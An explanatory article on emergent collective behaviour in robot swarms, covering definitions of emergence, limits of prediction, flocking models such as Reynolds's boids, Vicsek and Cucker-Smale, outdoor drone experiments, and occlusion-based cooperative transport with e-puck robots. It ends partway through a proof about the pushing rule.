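# Emergent Collective Behaviour in Robot Swarms: How It Is Designed and How Far It Can Be Predicted

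## What a robot swarm is and what it means to predict one

A robot swarm is a group of robots, usually alike, that coordinate through local sensing and communication without a central controller. Each robot reacts to what it detects nearby, and the group as a whole flocks, gathers, spreads out or pushes a heavy object. The field began by imitating ants, bees and termites. *Improved Swarm Engineering* (Harwell and Gini, 2020) lists tasks researchers now have in mind for swarms, including collecting objects, carrying heavy loads, monitoring an environment and clearing up hazardous material. A swarm doing such work can lose a few robots and continue.

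A robot's controller is the program that turns its sensor readings into movements, and usually every robot in the swarm runs a copy of the same one. An individual-level description covers single robots and their rules, while a group-level description covers the swarm as a whole. Programmers write rules for individual robots, but customers and bystanders care about what the whole swarm does. Predicting a swarm is a research problem because it is hard to work out the group's behaviour from those rules.

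### A swarm held together by radio

In *Using Temporal Logic to Specify Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems*, Winfield, Sa and colleagues describe a very small controller called the alpha algorithm, which keeps a swarm together by radio. Each robot has a limited-range radio and a shorter-range collision sensor. It drives forward by default and every so often broadcasts an "are you there" message to count its neighbours, which reply if they are within range. If the count falls below a threshold, α, the robot turns 180 degrees and drives back. Once the count recovers, it turns in a random direction and continues forward. If the collision sensor detects something, the robot steers away from it. A controller like this is a finite-state machine, meaning that it consists of a few named behaviours (here forward, coherence and avoidance) and the conditions for switching between them.

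No robot in this swarm knows its own position or the direction of any other robot. The half-turn works because the robot had enough neighbours a moment earlier, so turning back will probably take it towards them. The random turn stops the swarm from collapsing. The robots form a loose cloud that holds together even in open space. Raising α makes the cloud smaller and more tightly connected.

Suppose a customer wants the cloud to be twenty metres across. The programmer can't set this width directly in the controller, because it is a property of the group. The programmer can change α, the radio range or the driving speed, all of which act on one robot at a time. What a robot does next depends on which others are in range, and that depends on their earlier turns, which depended on which robots were in range then. Nobody knows this sequence of meetings in advance, and one random turn can change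 it.

*Automatic Off-Line Design of Robot Swarms* (Birattari, Ligot and colleagues, 2019) attributes the difficulty of designing swarms to the same features that make them attractive: control is spread across the robots, many of them are interchangeable, and their arrangement constantly changes. IRIDIA, the artificial-intelligence laboratory of the Université Libre de Bruxelles, considers the lack of a general design method an obstacle to using swarms in the real world.

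Designers have two main ways to find a rule for the individual robots. One is to write the controller by hand, often starting from a rule that biologists have proposed for an animal, then run it, watch the swarm and revise. The alpha algorithm was designed by hand. Garzón Ramos, a swarm researcher quoted in Advanced Science News' *Autonomous robot swarms come together to perform a variety of missions*, calls hand design slow and hard to reproduce from one task to the next. The other way is automatic search, in which the designer defines a score for the group's performance and an optimisation algorithm tries many individual controllers, keeping those whose swarms score well. The designer no longer has to guess the individual rule, but can end up with a controller that works for reasons nobody has identified.

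### What "emergent" means

Researchers call the cohesion of the alpha swarm emergent, a word they use in several senses. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms*, a 2026 paper, defines emergent behaviour as swarm-level order that arises from local perception, interaction between neighbours and feedback from the surroundings, and that neither the individual robot's program nor a central controller spells out. This definition is close to ordinary engineering use. Collective behaviour is the wider class, since it includes robots carrying out a shared plan even if nothing about the result is emergent.

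This leaves open how hard it must be to work out the group's behaviour from the individual rules before that behaviour counts as emergent. The philosopher Mark Bedau centred his definition on that difficulty, first in *Weak Emergence* (1997) and then more fully in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, which separates nominal, weak and strong emergence.

A property is nominally emergent if a whole can have it but its parts cannot. A cup of water, for example, is transparent even though no single water molecule is. The cohesion of the alpha swarm is also nominally emergent, because one robot cannot be "together", and so is nearly every other property of a group. Bedau thinks the notion is too broad to be very useful on its own. A circle's shape is nominally emergent because its points have no shape, yet anyone who knows that all the points lie at the same distance from a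 centre can derive it in one step. Bedau calls properties that follow this easily "resultant".

A nominally emergent property is weakly emergent if and only if it is "derivable from all of S's micro facts but only by simulation", where S is the system. The micro facts are the rules for how the parts change, the state and location of every part, any outside input, and the outcome of any chance events. Simulation means working through the local interactions moment by moment. If a formula gives the answer without these intermediate steps, the property is resultant rather than weakly emergent.

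Strong emergence also requires the whole to have causal powers that do not reduce to those of its parts. Consciousness is the usual candidate. Bedau finds no evidence that strong emergence plays any part in present-day science, and there is no reason to invoke it for robots that run a known program under ordinary physics.

Bedau's main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Some starting patterns are easy to work out on paper, such as a two-by-two block of living cells, which never changes. But a five-cell pattern called the R pentomino throws out debris in all directions, and Bedau sees no way to find out whether it grows for ever except to run it. It stops growing after 1,103 steps. The rule is short and involves no randomness,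 so the difficulty comes entirely from the interactions between cells.

### In the system or in the observer?

Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, argue that the type of emergence depends on what an observer knows. They restate Bedau's types in terms of feedback. Write pᵢ for the visible state of robot i (its position, say), uᵢ for its control action and P for the states of all the robots together. In nominal emergence the change in pᵢ depends only on the robot itself and on outside instructions:

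dpᵢ/dt = fᵢ(pᵢ, uᵢ, t)

In weak emergence it depends on the others as well:

dpᵢ/dt = fᵢ(P, uᵢ, t)

Vega and Nowzari's test case is six evenly spaced dots moving round a circle at constant speed. The dots might be painted on one turning disc, in which case there is only one object and nothing emerges. They might be separate objects that are carried round by a current and do not affect one another. They might be robots with a single sensor that turn one way when they detect another robot ahead and the other way when they do not, a rule that produces a circle under the right conditions. Or they might be robots whose controllers were written to form a circle round a target. All four give the same trajectories. Vega and Nowzari conclude that an observer cannot tell from a recording of movements, however complete, which type of emergence took place or whether the system is a swarm, and must also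 know how the system works internally.

Bedau holds that weak emergence is a property of the system and depends on whether a short-cut derivation exists, even if nobody has found it. Discovering one would change which properties people think are weakly emergent, but not which ones are. Where no short-cut exists, even a perfect calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps. *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* (Bedau 2008) defends this position against the charge that "emergent" is a name for ignorance. The charge persists in an objection by the philosopher Wilson, reported in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, that a definition based on what can be derived is about knowledge, whatever its author intended.

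The observer's view looks untenable if it equates emergence with surprise. Gershenson (2024) points out in *Self-Organizing Systems* that emergence would then measure our ignorance and shrink as we learned. A swarm would stop being emergent once someone predicted it correctly. Gershenson prefers to describe emergence as information present at one scale and absent at another. Vega and Nowzari also want labels that stay fixed once the observer's knowledge is fixed.

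In the six-dot example, the movements are not enough to identify the mechanism, but there is still a fact about it, since each of the four stories is either true or false of a given set of dots. A swarm engineer seldom has to infer the mechanism from movements alone, because the source code and the robots are available to inspect. Someone still has to decide which parts count as the micro level and which patterns deserve a name, and Bedau himself grants the first of these choices. But for robots that people have designed, whether anyone could derive a pattern without running the swarm does not depend much on who is looking.

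### Ducks, drones and starlings

Vega and Nowzari apply their ideas to three cases. In Chicago's annual Ducky Derby, more than 75,000 rubber ducks are put into the river and drift along in something like a flock. In a drone light show, several hundred drones form the image of a bird. In the third case, starlings gather in shifting clouds called murmurations. Most people say that the starlings are a swarm and the ducks are not. Engineers tend to consider the drones a swarm, but biologists tend to disagree.

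Vega and Nowzari propose six conditions for deciding which of these are swarms: several agents, similar to one another, with a recognisable group behaviour, some agency (each agent senses and acts), local interactions, and decentralised control without a leader. Starlings meet all six, but the ducks and the drone show lack agency and decentralised control. The list is strict, as only four of the thirteen earlier definitions they compare with it contain every condition, and several of the others allow robots of different kinds. But a looser test, such as "agents that cooperate on a group task", would admit a basketball team and might exclude starlings, if each bird is only trying to get away from a hawk.

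The ducks are hard to classify. Vega and Nowzari use them as an example of nominal emergence, which has no feedback, but in their own checklist they mark the ducks as interacting locally, and floating ducks do bump into each other. If one duck's motion depends on its neighbours', the second equation above applies and the emergence is weak. It is probably weak under Bedau's definition too, because it is hard to imagine a formula for where 75,000 colliding ducks end up. The duck race would then be weakly emergent but still not a swarm. The bird in the drone show looks impressive, but it is resultant because it follows from the flight plan in one step.

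Emergence and being a swarm are separate matters, and an engineer can predict little from the resemblance between two group behaviours. Vega and Nowzari stress that systems that look alike in a controlled setting can behave very differently when disturbed. If a scripted drone show in the shape of a bird loses one drone, the shape is left with a hole, whereas a flock of starlings closes the gap when it loses a member.

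### The argument that prediction is a contradiction

If simulation is the only way to derive weakly emergent behaviour, predicting it can seem impossible. The argument is that predicting an outcome means knowing it before it happens, but an emergent outcome can be known only by going through the process that generates it, and by then one has observed the outcome rather than predicted it. Vega and Nowzari therefore call the idea of predicting emergence self-contradictory, since anyone who wants to learn the outcome has to "press play and find out". Gershenson similarly writes that there is "no shortcut to the future" in systems whose interactions create new information.

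The last step fails when the simulation and the real swarm are separate processes, because the simulation can finish first. If a computer runs a faithful simulation on Monday and the robots drive out on Tuesday, Monday's run is a prediction in the ordinary sense, much as a weather forecast is, even without a short cut. But Bedau's list of micro facts includes every chance event, which for real robots would mean each random turn, wheel slip and lost radio message. The engineer cannot know these in advance and so cannot use the simulation to predict exactly what the swarm will do at a given moment. Instead, the engineer has to run it many times and report how often each outcome occurs.

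Such frequencies can be very informative even when exact outcomes cannot be predicted. Bedau's paper shows this with two variants of the Game of Life. If a living cell needs exactly three living neighbours to survive, every starting pattern soon shrinks to a few still or blinking remnants. If birth and survival each require exactly two living neighbours, a chaotic mixture of living and dead cells spreads over the grid from virtually any start. Both variants are weakly emergent, because only simulation can show exactly which cells will be alive, yet the kind of outcome is "very easy to predict" after a little experimenting. The original Game of Life has no such typical behaviour, and changing a single cell can change the whole outcome. Knowing that a system is weakly emergent is therefore not enough to determine whether it is predictable for practical purposes.

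Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, went further and looked for short cuts at a blurred level of description. They took the 256 simplest one-dimensional cellular automata, rows of cells in which each cell's next value depends on itself and its two neighbours. For each rule f they grouped the cells into blocks, replaced every block by a single symbol (call this blurring C) and searched for a new rule g on the blurred row such that

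C(f applied T·t times to the start) = g applied t times to C(start)

This means that running the full system and then blurring it gives the same result as blurring it first and then running the coarse system. They succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules. One of the 240, rule 146, produces patterns that look random. When its cells are grouped in blocks of three, and a block counts as 1 only if all three cells are 1, the blocks follow rule 128, a very simple rule that correctly describes how the larger structures die out.

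The coarse versions of the 240 rules are more compact than the originals, but they may be just as complicated in kind, and some carry almost no information. Rule 110 can carry out any computation and therefore has no general short cut, yet one of its coarse versions is a row that goes blank after a single step. Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call that result trivial. Their systems are also noiseless grids, which are very different from robots on a floor. Still, their results refute the general claim that a system without short cuts is unpredictable. Whether a useful coarse description exists depends on what one wants to know and has to be checked case by case.

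Explaining, forecasting and guaranteeing a swarm's behaviour are three different achievements, which "press play" treats as one. Explaining a behaviour means showing why the individual rules lead to it. Forecasting means stating what the swarm will do, with some degree of confidence. Guaranteeing a behaviour means showing that every permitted course of events leads to it. *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, a 2026 paper, considers robots that learn coordinated motion from simple rewards, and observes that existing methods struggle to explain why such local behaviour produces collective behaviour. One could run those robots a thousand times and forecast the next run quite well without being able to explain it.

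A thousand good runs are also no guarantee, since the next one may contain a sequence of meetings that none of the others did. Winfield and colleagues therefore want proofs, arguing that few real applications would tolerate a mere possibility of the desired behaviour. Whether proof and testing together can make a swarm dependable enough for safety-critical use is a separate question. The R pentomino shows how simulation and proof can be combined. Simulation shows what happens up to step 1,103, and because the patterns left at that point either stay still or repeat, a short argument establishes what happens at every later step.

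### Four questions about a swarm's behaviour

"Can we predict the swarm?" is still too broad to answer because it combines at least four questions, and evidence that settles one may be irrelevant to the others.

**Will the behaviour appear?** For the alpha algorithm, Winfield and colleagues give one possible criterion, which is that from some moment on, every robot always has at least k others within radio range. This is either true or false of a given run, so one can test it or try to prove it.

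A prediction can cover how well and how fast a swarm performs. Two controllers may both keep a swarm together while one of them wastes most of its time on half-turns. Harwell and Gini imagine a choice between an algorithm that performs well on many problems but has no guarantees and one that has many guarantees but performs rather poorly. They suggest that either could be better, depending on the application.

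A prediction about a swarm should state which swarm sizes and surroundings it covers. With α set to 10, a swarm of ten robots can never settle, because no robot can have more than nine neighbours. Harwell and Gini measure emergence by comparing the performance of N interacting robots with that of N robots working independently. In the example they draw, interaction begins to improve performance at 50 robots, so a trial with twenty would have missed the effect. Surroundings matter too. Winfield and colleagues model radio range as a perfect circle, but it will not be one in a building full of metal shelving.

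**What else might appear?** Winfield and colleagues point out a gap in their condition about k neighbours. A swarm could meet it and still break into separate groups of k + 1 robots that drift apart, because every robot would still have its k neighbours. Harwell and Gini ask whether a design organises itself, scales up, copes with changing conditions and withstands noise and failures, but their list does not include unwanted extra behaviour. This is the hardest of the four questions to test, because the tester has to look for something nobody has described.

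### Simulators, e-pucks and the reality gap

Researchers usually look for answers first in a simulator, a program that computes the movements, collisions and sensor readings of many virtual robots. It can repeat a trial thousands of times cheaply. For the physical test, many laboratories use the e-puck, a two-wheeled robot about seven centimetres across that was developed for teaching at the Swiss university EPFL. Infrared sensors around its body detect nearby obstacles. A typical experiment puts about two dozen e-pucks or fewer in an indoor walled arena.

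The reality gap is the set of differences between simulation and the real world, which can make a controller perform worse on real robots than on simulated ones. Real wheels slip, two sensors of the same model give different readings, and messages get lost. In a swarm, each error changes which robots meet, so its effects can spread to robots that had no errors themselves. Vega and Nowzari consider it extremely difficult to transfer behaviours found in virtual swarms to physical ones.

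Automatic search can also produce controllers that do well in simulation but badly on real robots. Ligot, Hasselmann and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic design of robot swarms*, compare this to overfitting in statistics, where a very flexible model fits the quirks of its training data and then does badly on new data. A neural-network controller may be flexible enough to exploit peculiarities of the simulator. On this hypothesis, as controllers grow more complex, performance in simulation keeps improving while performance in reality rises and then falls. If that is right, simulation scores may not reliably predict which of two controllers will do better in reality, and only trials on real robots can measure how large the effect is.

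## Flocking: rules taken from animals and studied in computer models

The alpha algorithm keeps a swarm together but does not take it anywhere. Flocking, which means moving as a group in a shared direction without collisions, needs additional rules. The best-known ones come from computer animation. In *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, Reynolds (1987) wanted to animate a flock of birds without scripting every bird's path, so Reynolds programmed a single simulated bird, a "boid", and ran many copies of it together.

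### Three rules and how they combine

A boid avoids collisions with nearby flockmates, matches their velocity and stays close to them. Roboticists call these rules separation, alignment and cohesion. Each one produces an acceleration, which is a sum over the boid's neighbours. Reynolds stated the rules in words. One simple way to write them, for boid i at position xᵢ with velocity vᵢ, and with dᵢⱼ as the distance to neighbour j, is

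separation: Sᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ) / dᵢⱼ³

alignment: Aᵢ = Σⱼ (vⱼ − vᵢ)

cohesion: Cᵢ = Σⱼ (xⱼ − xᵢ)

Each separation term points away from a neighbour and has length 1/d², so a neighbour at half the distance pushes four times as hard. The alignment terms vanish once the velocities match. The cohesion terms point towards the neighbours. Deep inside the flock they roughly cancel because there are neighbours on all sides. At the edge they all point inwards and turn the boid back, so the flock keeps an edge even though no boid has information about where that edge is.

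The formulas also show why the flock needs no leader. If two boids see each other, their contributions to each other's acceleration are equal and opposite, so they cancel when summed over the whole flock. With equal weights and no limit on acceleration, the flock's average velocity therefore stays constant, and the boids settle on the average of their initial velocities.

Real programs limit each boid's acceleration, so it matters how they combine the rules. Reynolds began with a weighted average, which worked "pretty well" until a boid met a wall. If one rule called for a left turn and another for a right, the two nearly cancelled and the boid flew straight on. Reynolds replaced the average with a priority list. The program applies the most urgent rule first and continues down the list until the boid reaches its maximum acceleration. Two flocks that follow the same three rules can therefore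 behave differently in an emergency.

The rules also depend on each boid responding only to nearby flockmates. In an earlier version, every boid steered towards the centre of the entire flock, and a widely scattered flock rushed towards that one point. When boids steer towards the centre of their nearby flockmates instead, the flock can split around an obstacle. This suits robots, whose sensors have a short range.

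Reynolds showed that three local rules are enough to produce something that looks like a flock. This doesn't show that birds use those rules, and Reynolds conceded that the validity of the simulation was hard to measure objectively. Part of the evidence was that viewers recognised the simulated motion as flocking. The motion was also hard to foresee, even for the person who wrote the rules. The simulation was completely deterministic apart from its random starting state, but Reynolds reported spending a lot of time trying to get flocks to move as intended.

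### The Vicsek model and a number for order

Predicting a flock requires something to measure. Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, supplied it in 1995 with a much barer model, which drops separation and cohesion and keeps only alignment, with errors. Particles move over a plane at a constant speed v. At every step each particle takes the average heading of all particles within a radius r, itself included, and adds a random error:

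θᵢ(t+1) = ⟨θ(t)⟩ᵣ + Δθ, with Δθ drawn evenly from −η/2 to η/2

The average heading is the direction of the summed velocity vectors. Averaging the angles instead can give the wrong direction. For example, headings of 350 and 10 degrees would average to 180 degrees, roughly opposite to the way both particles are moving. The noise η ranges from zero, where particles match their neighbours' average heading exactly, to 2π, where headings are random.

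The order parameter is the length of the summed velocity vectors, divided by the number of particles N times their speed:

vₐ = |v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N| / (N·v)

It equals 1 when all particles move the same way. If four robots move at speed 1 with headings of 0, 0, 90 and 90 degrees, their velocities are (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), which add up to (2, 2). That vector has length √8, or about 2.83, and dividing by 4 gives about 0.71.

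This number is exactly 0 for headings of 0, 0, 180 and 180 degrees, although the robots form two perfectly aligned pairs. Random headings in a small group do not give 0. Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025), in *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*, put the expected value at about ½√(π/N), which is 0.28 for ten drones. The same formula gives 0.44 for four robots, so a single snapshot at 0.71 is weak evidence of flocking in a group of four but would be overwhelming evidence in a group of a thousand.

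Vicsek and colleagues simulated 300 particles in square boxes of different sizes, where a particle that left through one side re-entered from the opposite side. At low density and with little noise, the particles formed small groups that moved in different directions. At higher density and with more noise, the particles moved randomly, with some correlation between neighbours. At high density and with little noise, nearly all the particles moved in the same direction, which the model had not specified in advance.

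### From disorder to order

The change between disorder and order is a phase transition, a change in the state of a whole system at a threshold, as when water freezes. Alignment spreads a shared heading, while noise breaks it up. Density helps alignment because errors partly cancel when a particle averages over many neighbours. Particles that share a heading also stay together and pick up others as they move, which makes their patch denser and therefore better aligned. This feedback can spread order across the whole group if noise is below a certain level, but above that level patches dissolve faster than they grow.

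Vicsek and colleagues thought that the transition was continuous, with order growing from zero as (η_c − η)^0.45, where η is the noise level and η_c is the threshold. Even this curve is steep near the threshold. Lowering the noise a tenth of the way from the threshold to a given level produces more than a third of the order found at that level.

Grégoire and Chaté, in *Onset of collective and cohesive motion*, reran the model with far more particles and found that order changed abruptly at the threshold. Near it, a group of about 33,000 particles was either fairly ordered or fairly disordered, and rarely in between. They also found hysteresis, meaning that the state depends on the system's history as well as on the current noise. They attributed the smooth curve of 1995 to the small size of the groups.

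*Phase transitions in swarming systems* (2009) reviewed the dispute and argued instead for a continuous change, which persisted with 131,044 particles as long as they moved slowly. Horton and Holubec (2025), in *Order-Disorder Transition and Phase Separation in Delay Vicsek Model*, point to a likely reason for the conflict. The abrupt change occurs together with dense bands of aligned particles that travel through a sparse, disordered background. These bands form only above a minimum group size, which is larger for slower particles, so even a very large group can be too small to form them.

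In the current picture, a phase with travelling bands lies between disorder and uniform order. Duan, Chaté and colleagues (2026), in *Coexistence phase of the two-dimensional Vicsek model*, explored this phase on scales that almost nobody had tried before. They ran the model from 24 random starts with the same settings. One run ended with bands travelling in opposite directions in neighbouring lanes, and the other 23 ended with parallel or crossing bands. Opposed lanes largely cancel in the order parameter, so anyone watching only that number would mistake a highly organised pattern for a disordered one. The problem of unlisted behaviour therefore arises even in one of the simplest flocking models, three decades after its publication.

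For an engineer with twenty robots, whether the transition is continuous in an infinite system matters very little. Other features of it matter a good deal:

- A swarm that works at one noise level may fail at a slightly higher one, so a row of successful tests says little about conditions just outside the tested range.
- Near the threshold an average can mislead. An average order of 0.4 may come from a swarm that is at 0.7 half the time and at 0.1 the other half. Grégoire and Chaté's large group took about 100,000 steps to lose the memory of its state, so a short test could easily show only one of the two.
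- Long survival does not prove stability. Some of Duan and colleagues' patterns lasted for as long as anyone cared to run them, up to 100 million steps, but a disturbance in one place could destroy a globally ordered arrangement of bands.

Keeping the group together is a further problem. Particles in the basic Vicsek model stay near each other only because the box confines them, and in open space they would disperse. When Grégoire and Chaté added short-range attraction and repulsion, groups of 4,096 began to move without breaking up. Groups of 16,384 split near the threshold into clumps joined by thin filaments, and held together only when alignment was stronger. Testing only the smaller groups would not have revealed this splitting.

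### A guarantee and its conditions

Simulations like these can support forecasts. Cucker and Smale (2007), in *Emergent Behavior in Flocks*, proved a guarantee for a different model. Each bird adjusts its velocity towards those of the others, as in Reynolds's alignment rule, but the sum covers the entire flock and distant birds count for less. *Collective motion* (2010), a review by Vicsek and Zafeiris, gives the weight as

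aᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + dᵢⱼ²)^β

and over a time step h the velocity changes by h·Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(vⱼ − vᵢ). The exponent β sets how quickly influence fades with distance. If β is below ½, all velocities converge to a common one and the birds' relative positions settle, whatever the starting positions and velocities. If β is ½ or more, the same result holds provided the start satisfies an explicit inequality, which roughly requires the birds to begin close together with similar velocities. Otherwise the flock may disperse. When time advances in steps, the steps must also be short enough, because birds that overcorrect can swap velocities for ever.

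A simplified case with two birds on a line shows where the ½ comes from. Let x be the gap between them and v the speed at which it grows, with dv/dt = −v/(1 + x²)^β. Since v is itself dx/dt, widening the gap by a small amount dx costs dx/(1 + x²)^β of speed. Now take β = 1 and let the birds start side by side. Even if the gap grows for ever, the total speed lost is only

∫₀^∞ dx/(1 + x²) = π/2 ≈ 1.57

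Birds that separate at an initial speed of 1 come to rest relative to each other about 1.56 units apart. If the initial speed is 2, their relative speed never falls below 0.43, so they never flock. For β below ½ the integral is infinite, so the birds always end up aligned.

The theorem is especially useful because its conditions concern only the group's initial state, which an engineer can measure before launch. Earlier proofs for models with a sharp cut-off in range, such as Vicsek's, depended on the assumption that the group would stay sufficiently connected, which is much of what one wants to predict. Real robots, however, violate the theorem's conditions in several ways.

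In the model, every bird influences every other at any distance. A robot's radio or camera has a limited range, beyond which the weight is zero. The total loss of speed in the two-bird calculation is therefore finite for any β, and robots that separate fast enough will keep moving apart.

**Delay.** Cucker and Smale's birds respond to the others' current velocities. *Cucker-Smale model with finite speed of information propagation* (2021) extends the guarantee to information that takes time to arrive, but the result involves a critical propagation speed and assumes constant velocities before the start. In Horton and Holubec's simulations of the Vicsek model, short delays stabilised uniform order, while long ones favoured bands. At the higher of the two densities they tested, it took errors of up to 86 degrees either way to destroy order altogether with no delay, and up to about 122 degrees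 with a long delay. Their particles were fast, however, and earlier work with slow ones found that long delays reduced stability.

The original theorem assumes no noise. If every robot's velocity receives a fresh random error at each step, the velocities can't converge exactly and can at best stay close. *On the Stochastic Singular Cucker–Smale Model* (2020) includes noise that shrinks as velocities align, and gives a two-particle example that still fails to flock when the initial relative speed is too high.

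Cucker and Smale give their birds inertia, unlike Vicsek's particles, which turn instantly. But the birds can still accelerate in any direction, without limit or lag. A two-wheeled robot can't move sideways, and a drone takes time to reach a commanded position.

The theorem also leaves out collisions. Its birds are points, and two of them can pass through each other before the flock reaches a common velocity. The review by Vicsek and Zafeiris describes a later version of the model that keeps the birds a minimum distance apart. The guarantee applies to a robot swarm only if someone proves a version of the theorem that includes the robots' own limits.

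### Ten drones and an intruder

Verdoucq and colleagues looked for a phase transition in real drones. Each drone responds to the two neighbours that currently influence it most. An alignment gain sets how strongly it turns to match their headings, and an attraction gain sets how strongly it turns towards them. At close range attraction becomes repulsion, and this repulsion is the drones' only protection against collisions.

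In simulations of ten drones, the team varied the alignment gain from 0 to 0.4 and the attraction gain from 0.2 to 0.8. They found two main states. In "swarming" the drones stay in a loose cluster with little common direction, and in "schooling" they fly closely aligned. Alignment fluctuates most in a critical region between these states.

They then flew ten 500-gram quadcopters near Bordeaux in April 2025, in gusts of up to 33 kilometres an hour, with attraction fixed at 0.5. The transition also appeared outdoors, but its critical region covered gains from 0.1 to 0.2, compared with 0.05 to 0.075 in simulation. At a gain of 0.1, the swarm would school steadily in simulation but be at the edge of the critical region in real flight. Verdoucq and colleagues think the most likely cause of the difference is their simplified drone model, which represents the lag between command and movement by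 a single time constant of about 1.1 seconds.

The transition also depended on swarm size. With twenty simulated drones, the alignment gain needed for the same order roughly doubled. Crowding helps alignment in the Vicsek model, but each of these drones responds to only two neighbours, however many it has, which may be why adding drones made alignment harder.

The real swarm took about 5 seconds to line up after the team abruptly raised the gain, but about 15 seconds to fall out of alignment after they lowered it. Lining up was faster because high gain actively turns the drones into line, while at low gain they lose alignment only as disturbances build up.

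To test responses to a threat, the team sent another drone towards the centre of the swarm. They made the detailed comparison in simulation, with 200 repetitions per condition. Swarming groups opened up to let the intruder through but changed velocity little. Schooling groups stayed compact and swerved together. Groups in the critical region opened up about as widely as swarming ones, changed velocity about one and a half times as much, and recovered fastest. By these measures, the critical state responded best. In the outdoor flights, a swarm close to the critical region regained its alignment within 5 to 6 seconds.

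It is doubtful that "best" also means safest. In the critical region, the simulated intruder sharply reduced the smallest distance between drones, while in schooling that distance grew by about a metre. Verdoucq and colleagues acknowledge that the same sensitivity makes a critical swarm more vulnerable to measurement errors and gusts. There were few flights, with at least two repetitions of each scenario, and a ground station sent the drones their commands. The flights show that the transition still occurs with wind and real motors, but they did not test drones that sense each other on their own.

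### Flocking without measuring velocity

Alignment has a practical difficulty that the models hide: a robot can often measure where its neighbour is much more easily than how fast the neighbour is moving. Jond, Bakırcıoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Position-Based Flocking for Persistent Alignment without Velocity Sensing*, estimate relative velocity from the change in relative position since the start:

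vⱼ − vᵢ ≈ [(pⱼ − pᵢ) − (pⱼ(0) − pᵢ(0))] / t

where p is position and t the time elapsed. Dividing by t makes the term fade, so after a set time (10 seconds in their simulation) they stop the division and hold the strength constant.

With 50 simulated robots, this kept alignment near its maximum for the full 100 seconds. Without the constant floor, alignment weakened. A comparison model that used true velocities also flocked, but more loosely, with robots typically 2 to 3 metres apart instead of 1.5 to 2, and its direction kept drifting. The first model held a steadier heading, but its formation was less flexible. A possible reason is that once the division stops, the term in the formula no longer estimates velocity and acts more like a set of springs pulling the robots towards their starting arrangement. Jond and colleagues regard this as a fading memory, and they found that the initial spacing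 was not preserved, but the starting positions remain in the equation throughout.

Nine small wheeled robots then flocked coherently for two minutes in an indoor arena. An overhead motion-capture system supplied their positions, so the trial showed that the rule works with good position data, but not whether robots can collect that data themselves.

### Obstacles

Most of these models simulate flocks in empty space. Reynolds had already noticed that a repulsive force around an obstacle fails when a boid flies straight at it, because the force slows the boid without turning it. Robots that combine attraction to a goal with repulsion from obstacles have a related problem. They can stop short of the goal at a local minimum, where the forces balance. *GO-Flock* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that even impressive demonstrations, including an outdoor flock of 30 drones, often avoid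 the issue by assuming obstacles with simple geometric shapes. Tuning the flocking rules with an evolutionary algorithm, as was done for that flock, can't fix this if the simulated obstacles are too simple.

Tan and colleagues add a planner that picks a waypoint around whatever blocks the direct path, while the flocking rules control spacing. They accept that the flock sometimes splits to pass an obstacle, for the sake of speed and safety. They tested the system with six real drones and three virtual ones flying together through a simulated forest. The computer-generated depth images included the trees but not the other drones, which a real camera would have captured.

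## Collective transport: a mathematical proof and its test on robots

Collective transport is when several robots move an object too large or heavy for one. It is a good task for studying prediction because success is easy to define as the object reaching its destination. A team at the University of Sheffield proved that a simple pushing rule always succeeds under ideal conditions, then counted how often it succeeded with twenty real robots.

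### Ants and early box-pushing robots

Many ants carry large prey together. *Cooperative transport by ants and robots* (Kube and Bonabeau, 1998) reports that an ant that cannot move an item turns its body without letting go, then tries another position, and eventually fetches nestmates. Groups also realign and reposition when the item gets stuck. In one case, about 100 ants carried an earthworm more than 5,000 times as heavy as one of their smaller workers, at about 40 per cent of the speed of an ant carrying an ordinary load alone. The ants seem to coordinate through the item, since moving it changes what the other ants feel.

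Parker (2015), in *Collective Manipulation and Construction*, credits Kube and Zhang with the first demonstration of robots pushing a box in this ant-inspired way. In the version with a fixed destination, the box carried a light and a spotlight near the ceiling marked the goal. Each robot drove to the box and looked up for the spotlight. It pushed if it saw the spotlight ahead, and otherwise moved anticlockwise round the box and tried again. At least two robots were needed to move the box. In simulations without a set destination, the robots sometimes surrounded the box evenly and their pushes cancelled out. Adding the two adjustments ants make, a small turn and a change of position, made success more likely.

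Kube and Bonabeau report 58 successful trials in which physical robots pushed a box to a goal, but they do not report how many trials failed, so the success rate is unknown. The robots also had to see the goal over the top of the box, which they could not do with a tall object.

### Pushing where the goal is out of sight

*Occlusion-Based Cooperative Transport with a Swarm of Miniature Mobile Robots* (Chen, Gauci and colleagues, 2015) describes a method in which a robot pushes an object only where the object blocks the robot's view of the goal. Similarly, someone who can't see a door because a wardrobe is in the way is on the right side to push the wardrobe towards the door.

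The controller is a finite-state machine. A robot starts by searching, wandering at random until its camera detects the object. It then approaches the object and, on reaching it, checks whether it can see the goal. If it cannot, it pushes by driving straight into the object's surface. If it can, it follows the object's edge to find a better place to push from. A robot that loses sight of the object at any stage goes back to searching.

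The team ran this controller on e-pucks, which recognised the object as the only blue thing in the arena and the goal as the only red thing. An e-puck has a single forward-facing camera, so it turns a full circle to look for the goal. When several robots push side by side, those in the middle may be unable to see past their neighbours, so only the two at the ends need to keep checking. When an end robot sees the goal, it leaves, and the next robot becomes the end of the line. In this way the robots adjust the line as the object turns, without exchanging messages.

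### Why the object must arrive

In the proof, the goal is at the origin and c is the object's centre of mass. Two straight lines from the goal just touch the object, one at a point a on the right and the other at a point b on the left, as seen from the goal. The goal is hidden from the far side of the outline between a and b, and visible from the rest.

Suppose that robots fill this far side evenly and push straight into the surface with equal force. Divide the outline between a and b into many short arrows laid end to end. The force on each piece is proportional to its length and at right angles to it, so it is the same arrow turned by 90 degrees. The short arrows add up to the single arrow from a to b, whatever curve they follow. In suitable units the total force is therefore

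F = R(b − a)

where R turns an arrow anticlockwise by 90 degrees. The line from a to b is called a chord. Two objects with the same chord receive the same total force, even if one has a much more rounded back.

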